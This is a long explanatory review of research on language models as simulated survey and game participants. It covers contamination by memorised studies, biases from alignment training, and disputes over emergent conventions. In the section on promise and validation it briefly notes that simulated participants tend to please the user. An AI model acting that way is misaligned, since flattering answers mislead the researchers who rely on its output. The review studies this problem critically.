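# How memorised data and alignment training bias language models that simulate people

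## Language models as simulated participants

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece. Since about 2022, social scientists have used these models as stand-ins for human research subjects. The researcher describes a person and a situation in ordinary language, the model generates an answer that person might give, and the researcher analyses many such answers as if people had supplied them. A model used this way is called a simulated participant, and the description of the person is called its persona.

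### Three uses

Surveys were an early application. *Out of One, Many* (2022) introduced "silicon sampling", in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, received first-person backstories with demographic details and answered survey questions in character. The paper also coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a single model can reproduce the differing attitudes of many groups and their intersections, such as female Republicans or Black immigrants.

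Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave GPT-4 a question from a 1986 paper by Kahneman and colleagues, who had put it to Canadians in Toronto and Vancouver. A hardware store sells snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a big snowstorm. Respondents were asked whether this was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair, and about 82% of the Canadians chose "unfair" or "very unfair". Horton and colleagues put a persona such as "You are a socialist" or "You are a libertarian" before the question and collected 100 answers for each combination of persona and price. With left-leaning personas, GPT-4 always rated the $20 price "Unfair" or "Very Unfair", while its ratings with conservative and libertarian personas were more lenient. In about half of the combinations, it gave the same answer all 100 times,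 which would be very unlikely in a sample of 100 people.

Horton and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek) divide money between two players in an economic game. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from the human subjects of the original experiment, and differently from one another. When given a persona such as "You only care about your own payoff", they followed it almost perfectly. This is useful to an experimenter, but following a persona doesn't make a model resemble people, most of whom care about more than one thing.

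The most ambitious use is the simulated society, where many simulated participants, called agents, interact and the researcher studies what the group does. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes how widely these simulations vary in size. An influential 2023 system placed 25 agents in a small virtual town, where they kept daily routines and formed relationships. AgentSociety simulates city life with more than 10,000 agents. *SocioVerse2* (2026) simulated 19,235 agents over 15 time steps, which took about 275,000 calls to the model.

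Researchers simulate participants mostly for practical reasons. Representative samples of people are hard to recruit and cost money, and some of those invited never reply. Horton and colleagues ran their experiments in minutes for very little money. Some designs only work with a model. To test for a bias towards the status quo, the same researchers gave each of 24 simulated participants one budget decision in four versions, each with a different status quo. A human subject would probably notice that only the status quo had changed, but the model has no memory of earlier questions unless the researcher supplies it. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, also suggest using models for experiments that nobody could run on people, such as a trial of a large change in government policy.

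### What training puts into the answers

Developers first train a base model on an enormous body of text, including web pages, encyclopaedias and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where p is the probability that the model gives to token xₜ after all the tokens before it. The model learns to continue documents, and the objective has no term for helpfulness or politeness. Anthis and colleagues point out that a base model given the top of a questionnaire may continue it as a web page or the appendix of a paper would, instead of answering as a respondent.

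Alignment training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on written examples of requests paired with good responses. In learning from human feedback, people then compare alternative answers to the same request, and a scoring model learns to predict their preferences. The language model trains by reinforcement learning to produce answers that get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a scoring model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A model trained in any of these ways is an aligned model. Most simulations use aligned models, partly for lack of an alternative. Anthis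 and colleagues note that developers release most of the strongest models without their base versions.

Training leaves a model with priors, which are tendencies towards certain answers before it takes account of the details of the situation. Simulation depends on these priors, because a model without general knowledge of people could not predict that they resent a price rise after a snowstorm. Horton and colleagues attribute the method's usefulness to two kinds of social information in the training text: the large amount of ordinary writing in which people discuss what to buy or how to negotiate a job offer, and published social science.

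A prior is harmful when it determines the model's answer regardless of the situation. Suppose a researcher wants to know how bargaining changes when a player who refuses an offer receives a consolation payment. If the model gives the answer that fits ordinary bargaining whether or not the payment is offered, the researcher has measured the prior instead of the payment's effect.

One source of such priors is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains the study, its result or a close equivalent. Famous experiments appear in that data many times, in papers, textbooks and blog posts, usually with their findings. A model prompted with a familiar set-up can reproduce the finding from memory, and the output will look like a successful replication. The risk is greatest for classic experiments, which also have the best human data for comparison.

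Alignment training is the other source of bias. The people who write and rate training answers favour replies that are helpful, polite and fair-minded, and the model can keep answering this way even when it is supposed to play a spiteful bargainer or a bigoted voter. Alignment training can also cause narrowing (called mode collapse in the technical literature), in which a model's answers concentrate on a few options and vary less than people's do. A related distortion is normative bias, in which the model tends to predict what people ought to do, or what they approve of, instead of what they do.

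### The games and what people do in them

Six games recur in this research because each has simple rules and a human result that can be summarised as a number or a histogram. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) combines versions of all six in one test suite, SILICA. The settings and human figures below follow SILICA unless another source is named.

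In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet two defectors are worse off than two cooperators. In human studies, average cooperation mostly lies between 20% and 50%. Cooperation declines over repeated rounds, and defection rises in the final round. Cooperation also depends a good deal on the exact payoffs. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) compared 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that the temptation to defect against a cooperator best explained differences in cooperation among games with a fixed number of rounds.

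The ultimatum game is a bargaining game in which a proposer offers a responder a share of 100 points. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about points would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer would offer next to nothing. But when Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers, they found that proposers offered 40% of the total on average, and that responders refused 16% of offers and were more likely to refuse low ones.

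The dictator game removes the responder's right to refuse, so one player decides how much to give. Giving falls, though not to zero, and fear of refusal can't explain what remains. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2025), a meta-study that first appeared in 2011, covers more than a hundred experiments. On average, dictators give away about 28% of the money. Roughly a third keep everything, and about one in six split it equally.

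The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players each receive 20 points per round for ten rounds and decide how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so a contributed point is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 points. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, the free-rider gets 44 and the others get 24. People contribute about half of their points at first and about 15% by the tenth round. Many are conditional cooperators, who give if others give, so contributions fall as they see others hold back. In one variant, players can punish one another by giving up 1 point for every 3 they remove from the target, and this option raises contributions in human experiments.

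The 11–20 money-request game measures how many steps ahead people reason. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, let two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each receives the amount requested, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. The natural starting point is 20. A player who expects 20 should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Almost all subjects stopped within three steps, and the most common human choice is 17, three steps from 20.

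The naming game is used to study group behaviour. Twenty-four players meet in random pairs, and each proposes a name from a pool of ten, remembering only the last five encounters. Players earn a reward when their names match. Nobody sees the whole population, yet in the human experiments a shared name always emerged. A minority who keep proposing a different name can later overturn the shared one, once they make up between 21% and 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf counts a convention as formed when at least 95% of the last 50 encounters match.

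### Four senses of matching people

A model can "behave like people" by matching an average, a distribution, a change over time or a causal effect. Matching one of these is weak evidence that the model matches another.

The average is the easiest feature of human data to match and the least informative. A simulated population in which every dictator gives 28% has the right mean, but it contains nobody who keeps everything or splits equally. To compare whole distributions in the 11–20 game, Bin Tareaf uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which choices would have to move to turn the simulated histogram into the human one. Among the eleven models for which the study reports a distance, the best was about half a shekel per choice away from the human pattern and the worst nearly six, on a scale only nine wide. Many researchers never make such a comparison. Wu, Peng and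 colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most compared their results with human data, but fewer than half explicitly assessed the variance. Leaving out variance is harmless for some questions, but it matters a great deal when each person joins in only once enough others have, because the outcome then depends on how widely people's thresholds vary.

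Change over time is even harder to simulate. In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models in Bin Tareaf's study matched the human average in the first round, to within a preset margin of 10 percentage points, but none did by the tenth. Seven of the eleven contributed more at the end than at the start, whereas people contribute far less. The models were open-weight and small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems. They do show that comparing only the first round can miss this kind of failure.

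A causal effect is the difference made by a change such as a new message to voters or a minimum wage. A model can estimate an effect correctly even when its levels are wrong. If it overstates support for a policy by 20 points both with and without the message, its estimate of the message's effect is still exact. Models also sometimes get the level right and the effect wrong. People comparing policies mainly need the effect to be right, and Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that common practice does not test this. Researchers often judge simulated societies by whether the transcripts sound plausible, but an agent can sound like a voter and still respond to incentives in a way no voter would.

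### Promise and validation

Anthis and colleagues make the best-known case for using language models as simulated participants. Their main evidence is a study in which Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the treatment effects in 70 preregistered experiments on representative US samples. GPT-4 scored 91% on a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, while laypeople scored 84%. Models had improved steeply over a few years, as two versions of GPT-3 scored only 25% and −9%, and GPT-3.5 scored 82%. In another project, Park and colleagues built simulated versions of 1,052 real people from interview transcripts. The simulations predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

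Anthis and colleagues concede five problems: answers with too little variety, inaccurate portraits of particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-looking results from mechanisms unlike human ones, and poor generalisation to new settings. They consider all five tractable. They recommend using simulations now for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm, and expanding their use as the evidence allows. They also note that their best evidence, the study by Hewitt and colleagues, did not report how well GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, which are the ones science would gain most from predicting.

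In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) write from the older tradition of agent-based modelling, in which researchers program simple agents and watch what emerges. They say that field stalled after 2010, largely because critics found its models cut off from real data. Language models make the agents more lifelike, but their opaque internals, cultural bias and random variation between runs make simulations harder to check against reality. Larooij and Törnberg propose that a simulation should be accurate enough for its stated purpose. Validation should test the mechanism or outcome the simulation is meant to inform, rely on human data or preregistered benchmarks, and hold over repeated runs. Across 35 studies, they often found weaker checks, such as a judgement that the behaviour looked believable. They also warn that a pattern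 that appears to emerge from the simulation may already be described in the language model's training data.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because they rest on different kinds of study. The strongest results that Anthis and colleagues cite concern isolated respondents. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed only simulations with interacting agents, so they left out work such as the interview-based project. In practice, they disagree about whether accuracy in single answers carries over to groups. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since Bin Tareaf notes that even the interview-based agents did worse in interactive economic games than in surveys.

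Language models also have mixed success at simulating isolated respondents. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports one method that reproduced human rankings of product concepts at about 90% of the reliability of repeated human surveys. It also cites a study of the European Social Survey in which simulated country averages had essentially no correlation with the real ones (a median of −0.03) when the prompt omitted the country, and a correlation of 0.52 when the prompt named it. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of generating survey samples with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, one much quicker than the other, and found that both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

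## How published experiments in the training data supply the answers

A contaminated model may have learned a study's wording, finding or structure, or the events that followed the study, and each affects the simulated choice differently.

### From training text to simulated choice

Published experiments influence a model's answers most directly through memorised text. A model trained to predict the next token can memorise a frequently repeated passage almost word for word. When a researcher pastes a study's original instructions into a prompt, the model gives more weight to the text that usually followed them, which in a paper or textbook is a discussion of what the subjects chose. An aligned model won't normally recite that discussion, but the association can still shift its choice towards the reported number.

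A model can also reproduce a result without having memorised the experiment's instructions. Many textbooks and web pages mention that proposers in the ultimatum game offer around 40% of the money. A prompt that describes a split of 100 points with a right of refusal is enough to trigger that association and lead the model to offer 40 or 50. Short summaries usually give the average offer but not the distribution, so a model that has learned only the summary may make every simulated proposer offer about the same amount.

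A model can sometimes recognise a published experiment from its structure alone. Suppose a researcher replaces the two prisoners with two airlines, each choosing a high or low fare, and keeps the payoffs in the same order. Few of the words match the original, but a capable model may identify a prisoner's dilemma and answer accordingly. Human subjects who have taken an economics course do this too, and a model that couldn't see such resemblances would be little use for simulation. Recognition becomes a problem when the researcher has changed a detail that should change the answer, but the model still answers as if it were the familiar game. Variants with changed payoffs are meant to detect this.

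Paraphrase contamination occurs because developers typically filter test material out of training data by deleting documents that share long runs of identical words with it. A blog post that retells an experiment in fresh words, or a lecture handout in another language, shares too few of these runs for the filter to catch it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, review research in which paraphrased and translated test questions passed through standard filters and still raised models' scores. They also cite audits that found leakage of between 1% and 45% in popular question-answering benchmarks. Those audits covered exam-style questions, so the percentages may not hold for behavioural experiments, but the filters miss paraphrases and translations of both. Even if a researcher searches a training corpus for a study's exact instructions and finds nothing, the model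 may still have learned about the study from another account of it.

### The 11–20 game as a test case

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, chose the 11–20 money-request game because models were unlikely to have memorised it. The game is newer and less famous than the classic ones, and its rules are very simple. Between February and April 2024 they tested eight models on it: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Llama 2. Each model played in 1,000 separate sessions, and the researchers compared its requests with those of the 108 people in Arad and Rubinstein's original experiment.

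All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one. The advanced models other than GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19 or 20, which takes one step of reasoning or none, while the most common human request is 17. In some cases, a model gave the same number more than 98% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers covered every level of reasoning and varied more than people's do. The larger and newer models were not consistently closer to people than the smaller ones.

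The models didn't play the game's equilibrium either. *General Social Agents* (2025) points out that the game has no equilibrium in which each player settles on one number, because each would then want to undercut the other or go back to 20. In equilibrium, players choose at random among several numbers, with a set probability for each. Asking for 20 pays 20 for certain. Asking for a lower number x pays x + 20·p(x+1) on average, where p(x+1) is the probability that the other player asks for exactly one more. Players will only mix between requests that pay the same, so each request in use must also be worth 20, which gives p(x+1) = (20 − x)/20. The probabilities are 5% for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. The remaining 25% falls on 15, and anything lower pays less than 20. A rational player would ask for 19 or 20 only 15% of the time.

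Gao and colleagues also used two variants from the original experiment. In one, a player who asks for 20 earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. This makes 20 a more attractive starting point, and people respond by choosing 19 more often. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12. In the other variant, any request below 20 carries the same fixed cost. People choose much as they did before, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet shifted markedly.

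To check for memorisation, the researchers asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions of the 11–20 game, and did the same for the beauty contest, a much older game. Players of the beauty contest pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The models reproduced its instructions correctly in 75% to 100% of attempts. For the 11–20 game, seven models never succeeded, and Claude 3 Sonnet succeeded in 2.9% of attempts. The paper's introduction describes recall of classic games as generally perfect, which is a somewhat stronger claim than this result for one classic game supports.

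Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. Their own models reasoned less deeply than people in the 11–20 game, whose rules the models could not recite. This contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that models' good results in the beauty contest come partly from memory. A model that recites the rules was trained on the text, but its choice may still have come from somewhere else. A model could also have learned that people tend to ask for 17 or 18 in the 11–20 game without memorising its rules. The games also differ in more than fame, since textbooks give a single number as the solution to the beauty contest and the 11–20 game has no such number to learn. A cleaner test would keep the game fixed and vary only whether the model had been trained on text about it.

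The poor results may have other causes. When the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, both Claude 3 models answered that asking for one shekel more than the other player, instead of one less, would earn the bonus. GPT-3.5 often picked 12, 15 or 16 and explained that these were the highest requests sure to make a profit. Claude 3 Opus explained that it chose high numbers out of fairness, so that the other player could gain more, which looks like an effect of alignment training. These explanations are weak evidence about what produced the choices, since GPT-4 attributed its choice of 19 to loss aversion but made the same choice in the variant that fixes the losses.

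All of these models are now old, and newer ones may have learned the game. Gao and colleagues warn that their results could change once a model memorises the game or their paper, which reprints the rules. *General Social Agents* tabulates the human choices for all three versions. If a current model chose 17 in the original game, the result would be harder to interpret than GPT-4's failure in 2024, because the answer has had many more chances to enter the current model's training data.

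The failure in the original game is not universal, since some of the small models in Bin Tareaf's study came close to the human pattern. Later research has mostly moved to new versions of the game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, a version with five players arranged in a ring. The prompt states how sophisticated the other players are, and the model has to pick the best reply. This tests whether a model can reason to a given depth, not whether it stops reasoning where people do. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) is closer to what a social scientist needs. It builds its simulated players from human choices in 596 versions of the game with different payoffs, and compares them with 2,502 human choices in 884 other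 versions, which are too unfamiliar for a model to answer by remembering that people choose 17.

### Textbook solutions and human data

Even a model that remembers a game perfectly may not answer as people do, because the training data contains both the theoretical solution and the human results. In the beauty contest, these two can differ widely. If everyone picked at random, the average would be 50 and the best guess about 33. A player who expects others to guess 33 should guess 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to about 15 and eventually to zero, the textbook solution. In the original experiments, people's first guesses clustered near 37. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that frontier models guessed about 18 when Alekseenko and colleagues tested them on such games in 2025. That is roughly halfway between the human figure and the textbook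 solution.

Po Han Teo, an independent researcher in Singapore, had already proposed a general explanation. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, starts from the custom in behavioural economics of treating a human decision as a rational baseline plus a correction:

y_human = y_strategic + δ

y_model = y_strategic

Here y is the choice, y_strategic is what the classical theory of the game prescribes, and δ is the systematic human deviation from it. On this account, δ exists because people can't carry out the full calculation and rely on shortcuts. A language model can skip the calculation and retrieve y_strategic from worked solutions in textbooks and exam answers, so the limits that produce δ don't affect its answer. In an unfamiliar game, the model would have to compute the answer and would make errors, but these would not have the same pattern as human errors.

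The proposal fits some of the fifteen studies that Teo reviews. In 2024, Kitadai and colleagues found that simulated ultimatum game players with better reasoning produced results closer to theory and further from real experiments. If this holds generally, improving a model's reasoning could make it a worse stand-in for people. But the same trend would appear whether a model worked out the equilibrium from the rules or remembered it, so the finding doesn't establish that the models retrieved the answer from their training data.

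Other studies in the same review contradict the equations. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the classical solution is never to cooperate, Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Teo's account would put the model at 0%, 37 points below people, but the model deviated from theory more than people did. GPT-3.5 was also more generous than people in the dictator game, where the theoretical solution is to give nothing. Teo describes models overall as fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In several of these games, fairness and cooperation are the opposite of equilibrium play, so a single mechanism can't easily explain all three tendencies. Alignment training is a more natural explanation for the generous answers.

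The evidence is also thin. The paper reports no new experiments and takes much of its evidence from abstracts, from which the size of a difference could rarely be extracted. Its definitions are loose too. The baseline can be the usual equilibrium or, where that seems implausible, a model of limited reasoning, and δ is whatever the baseline does not explain. A critic could therefore fairly ask which results would count against the theory.

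Teo proposes ways to refute it. One is to find a model that shows the human pattern of deviations from theory in a well-known game without a prompt that invites them. Another is to test models on new games, after searching public training data to confirm that the payoffs and names don't appear there, and see whether the deviations look human. That check is weaker than it seems, because the search could miss a paraphrase of the game. Teo also suggests giving the same game in at least five wordings, expecting that human deviations would stay stable while retrieved ones would vary. That prediction is doubtful, since a model that recognises a game by its structure could retrieve the same answer whatever the wording. Finally, Teo predicts that people deviate from theory more when they face a named opponent than when they see only group totals, and that models won't share this tendency.

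In the follow-up experiment, published a month later, Teo used Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models played the beauty contest and a ten-round public goods game under 360 combinations of settings. Human contributions fell over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, yet they did not cut their contributions in an announced final round. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of play suited to the category of game and keeps to it, without updating its beliefs from round to round.

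This differs from the earlier claim, because a player who followed the classical solution would contribute nothing from the start. Other causes are also possible. Base versions of the models opened with lower contributions than instruction-tuned versions. Both had the same initial training on text, so memory of published games can't alone explain the gap. The missing last-round effect may also be specific to these models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models do switch to defection in the final round. That switch could also be recall, because last-round defection is a standard textbook example.

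*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models differed from people in no common direction. As responders in the ultimatum game, all except DeepSeek would accept less than people do, which is closer to the textbook solution. But as proposer, Qwen offered more than people do. In the public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less. Training data full of textbook solutions may well pull models towards theory in some games, but it isn't the only influence.

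### Knowledge of later events

Simulated forecasters, investors and historical figures are not supposed to know what happened next. But if a researcher asks a model trained in 2025 to play an investor in the summer of 2008, the model has already learned from years of writing about that autumn's crash, and the persona doesn't remove this knowledge. The effect may be hard to see because the simulated investor might never mention a crash. Later accounts of that summer dwell on the warning signs, so the simulated investor could still give those signs far more weight than real investors did.

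Telling the model to ignore later events does not seem to solve the problem. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models told to "pretend not to know" an outcome did not reliably act as if they didn't know it. This undermines tests of forecasting on past events, because a model may forecast correctly by remembering the outcome.

Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using a war that began after their models' training had ended. At each of 11 moments in the Middle East conflict between 27 February and 6 March 2026, they gave frontier models only the news published up to then and asked what would follow. The questions included 42 that could later be checked against events. The models often reasoned well about military and economic pressures, but less consistently about political signals among many parties. At first they tended to expect rapid containment, and as the news accumulated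 they moved towards predicting a long, entrenched conflict.

A simulation of historical actors should reproduce mistakes like that early one. A model trained after the conflict might avoid the mistake and give a simulated diplomat of February 2026 the outlook of someone who had read the history. The study doesn't measure how large this effect would be, because it doesn't compare its forecasts with those of a model that knew the outcome. That comparison would require two otherwise similar models with different training dates.

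### Predictions of unpublished experiments

If models could only recall results, they should fail on experiments that were unpublished when they were trained. The best evidence that they don't fail is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues cite in favour of simulation. The study covered 70 survey experiments, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how different Americans would respond to the material in each condition, and the predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions.

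Across the whole archive, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, before any adjustment for measurement error. For the unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90. GPT-4 could therefore predict these effects well without having read the results. The two sets contain different experiments, so the higher correlation for unpublished studies doesn't mean that contamination makes predictions worse.

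An expanded version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, later appeared in *Nature* with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations were again high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, and prominent open-weight models also predicted the results well. In a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

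The predicted effects were systematically too large. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says they were around twice the real size. The correlation can still be high because it doesn't depend on scale. If three messages really shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1. A researcher could use those predictions to choose the best message, but could be badly misled about whether a campaign was worth its cost.

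These findings rule out recall of the particular result, at least for the unpublished studies, but the model may still have drawn on similar experiments. A new test of a persuasive message may resemble hundreds of published ones, and a model that has learned which messages usually work can predict the new result from the old ones. For many purposes, researchers want a prior that works this way. Success at such predictions gives less assurance about a situation with no close precedent, and the archive consists of text-based surveys in one country.

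The findings are also compatible with the failures in the 11–20 game, because a model can rank the effects of different treatments well without matching the distribution of people's choices in a strategic game. Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the first task, and Gao and colleagues tested it on the second.

Other impressive forecasts are less informative about contamination. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4's forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for a group of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This is evidence against recall only if the results were still private when GPT-4 was trained. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports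 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but these came from the published literature, so the model may have seen some of the results in training.

Using newly written questions is another way to avoid the problem. *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应*, a Chinese news article (冯, 2026), describes a study in which Rotem Monsa and colleagues had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and the other on an astrology textbook. Before 600 people filled in the questionnaires, GPT-4 predicted the average answers and the correlations between questions. Its predictions were highly accurate for both questionnaires. No data for these questions had been published, though the training data must contain a lot of writing about the traits they describe.

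Simulations that predict average effects well do not reliably predict how those effects differ between people. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) found that simulations with GPT-4o were most useful for predicting the direction of a treatment's overall effect. The study also tested whether the effect varied with people's characteristics, and the simulation matched the human data in 91 of 108 cases (84%). In all 91, neither showed a significant difference. Six differences appeared only in the human data, and eleven appeared only in the simulation.

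*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared the predictions of fine-tuned language models with those of an ordinary regression fitted to the same training data. The language model was more accurate in one of 72 comparisons and less accurate in 26, with no detectable difference in the other 45.

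## The dispute over whether naming conventions emerge or are recalled

Contamination is harder to establish in a simulated group than in a single answer, because the published finding describes the whole group's eventual behaviour, while each simulated participant only makes a series of small choices. Researchers have argued over this most directly for the naming game, in which randomly paired players try to say the same name.

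### The original experiment

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model. Each agent chose a name from ten single letters, which were listed in a new random order every time. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and there was no reward for agreement across the group. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points. It described a 100-round game between two players and did not mention that partners changed or that a larger group existed.

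The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With all four models, the groups came to use a single letter. Llama 3 groups also did so with 200 agents, and with all 26 letters to choose from. The researchers wanted to know how populations of AI systems behave, and did not offer their agents as stand-ins for people. But they noted that peculiarly artificial behaviour in such a simple game would be a reason for caution in simulating human societies.

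Any letter would have served equally well, but groups settled on some far more often than others. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A before they had any history, which explains why their groups settled on A. When the only choices were Q and M, none of the four models significantly favoured either letter on the first move, but groups settled on M in most or all of the runs. The researchers call this a collective bias, a preference that appears in the group although a single agent, tested alone, does not show it.

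They traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the third move, before which neither letter had a significant advantage. Agents repeated their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. But an agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the letters reversed chose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences build up because each additional M makes the next match on M more likely. They also found biased outcomes with pairs of random six-character strings, which they had selected so that a lone agent chose each string about equally often.

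In another experiment, every agent began with a memory full of matches on one letter. The researchers then included committed agents, which always played the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that could make the group switch.

| Model | Runs won by M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
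| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Only Claude's result, 21%, falls within the 21% to 25% found in human groups. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the name Q switched to M without any committed agents.

### Two objections

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the conventions had emerged from the interaction. They first objected to a rule in the simulation code. In the classical naming game, each agent keeps a list of words, and when two agents match on a word, both delete all their other words. This makes another match on that word more likely for any kind of agent. They argued that if the code does this, it is trivial that the models pick the word again.

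Their second objection was contamination. A model that recognises a coordination game may have learned from its training data that players in such games repeat what worked, and that groups settle on a shared convention. Its choices would then look the same whether the convention was emerging or the model was reproducing a known result.

Barrie and Törnberg used a recognition probe, which tests outside the simulation whether models recognise the set-up. They gave the rules to 14 models, ranging from a Llama with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and collected ten answers from each. They asked whether the set-up resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications against passages from the answers. Most models identified a coordination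 game, though not the naming game specifically, and recommended repeating a successful choice. They did less well at predicting convergence, although many managed it.

The probe shows that the models had relevant knowledge, but not that they used it when they played. Its first question also encourages an analogy, and the probe included no comparison with a game absent from the literature. The advice to repeat a successful choice is weaker evidence still, because a model that had never read about coordination games could work it out from the payoffs in the prompt. In Bin Tareaf's later study of twelve small models, whether a model recognised a game did not predict how it played.

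Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, since its structure would remain recognisable. They suggest inventing a new game, but a useful one would have to capture some human behaviour of interest and be backed by evidence that people behave that way. They consider the problem close to intractable without control over the training data.

### The rule that keeps the matched word

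Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the rule of keeping a matched name as a standard part of the naming game. They wanted to explain how a group could agree on one name after different pairs had settled on different ones. The rule can hinder this because each successful pair holds on to its own choice, but it can also help by clearing out rival names. The published papers don't make clear how much the rule constrained the models. The prompt offered every name at each turn, and the 99.4% and 97.3% figures describe choices the model made.

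Later experiments in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) kept the rule in the code and left the model a single decision. One agent proposed a word, and the other agent's model was asked whether to add it to its list. If it answered yes, both agents deleted all their other words. If it answered no, the listener's list kept the new word alongside the old ones. In groups of 150 agents, Mistral 7B behaved almost like the classical game. Phi-3 14B, at the setting with the least randomness, accepted words it already held only about 75% of the time. Its agents accumulated more than 30 words each and had not agreed after 175,000 steps. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee agreement within a practical time, though the wording of the question may explain part of the failure, since a model asked whether to add a word already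 on its list can reasonably answer no.

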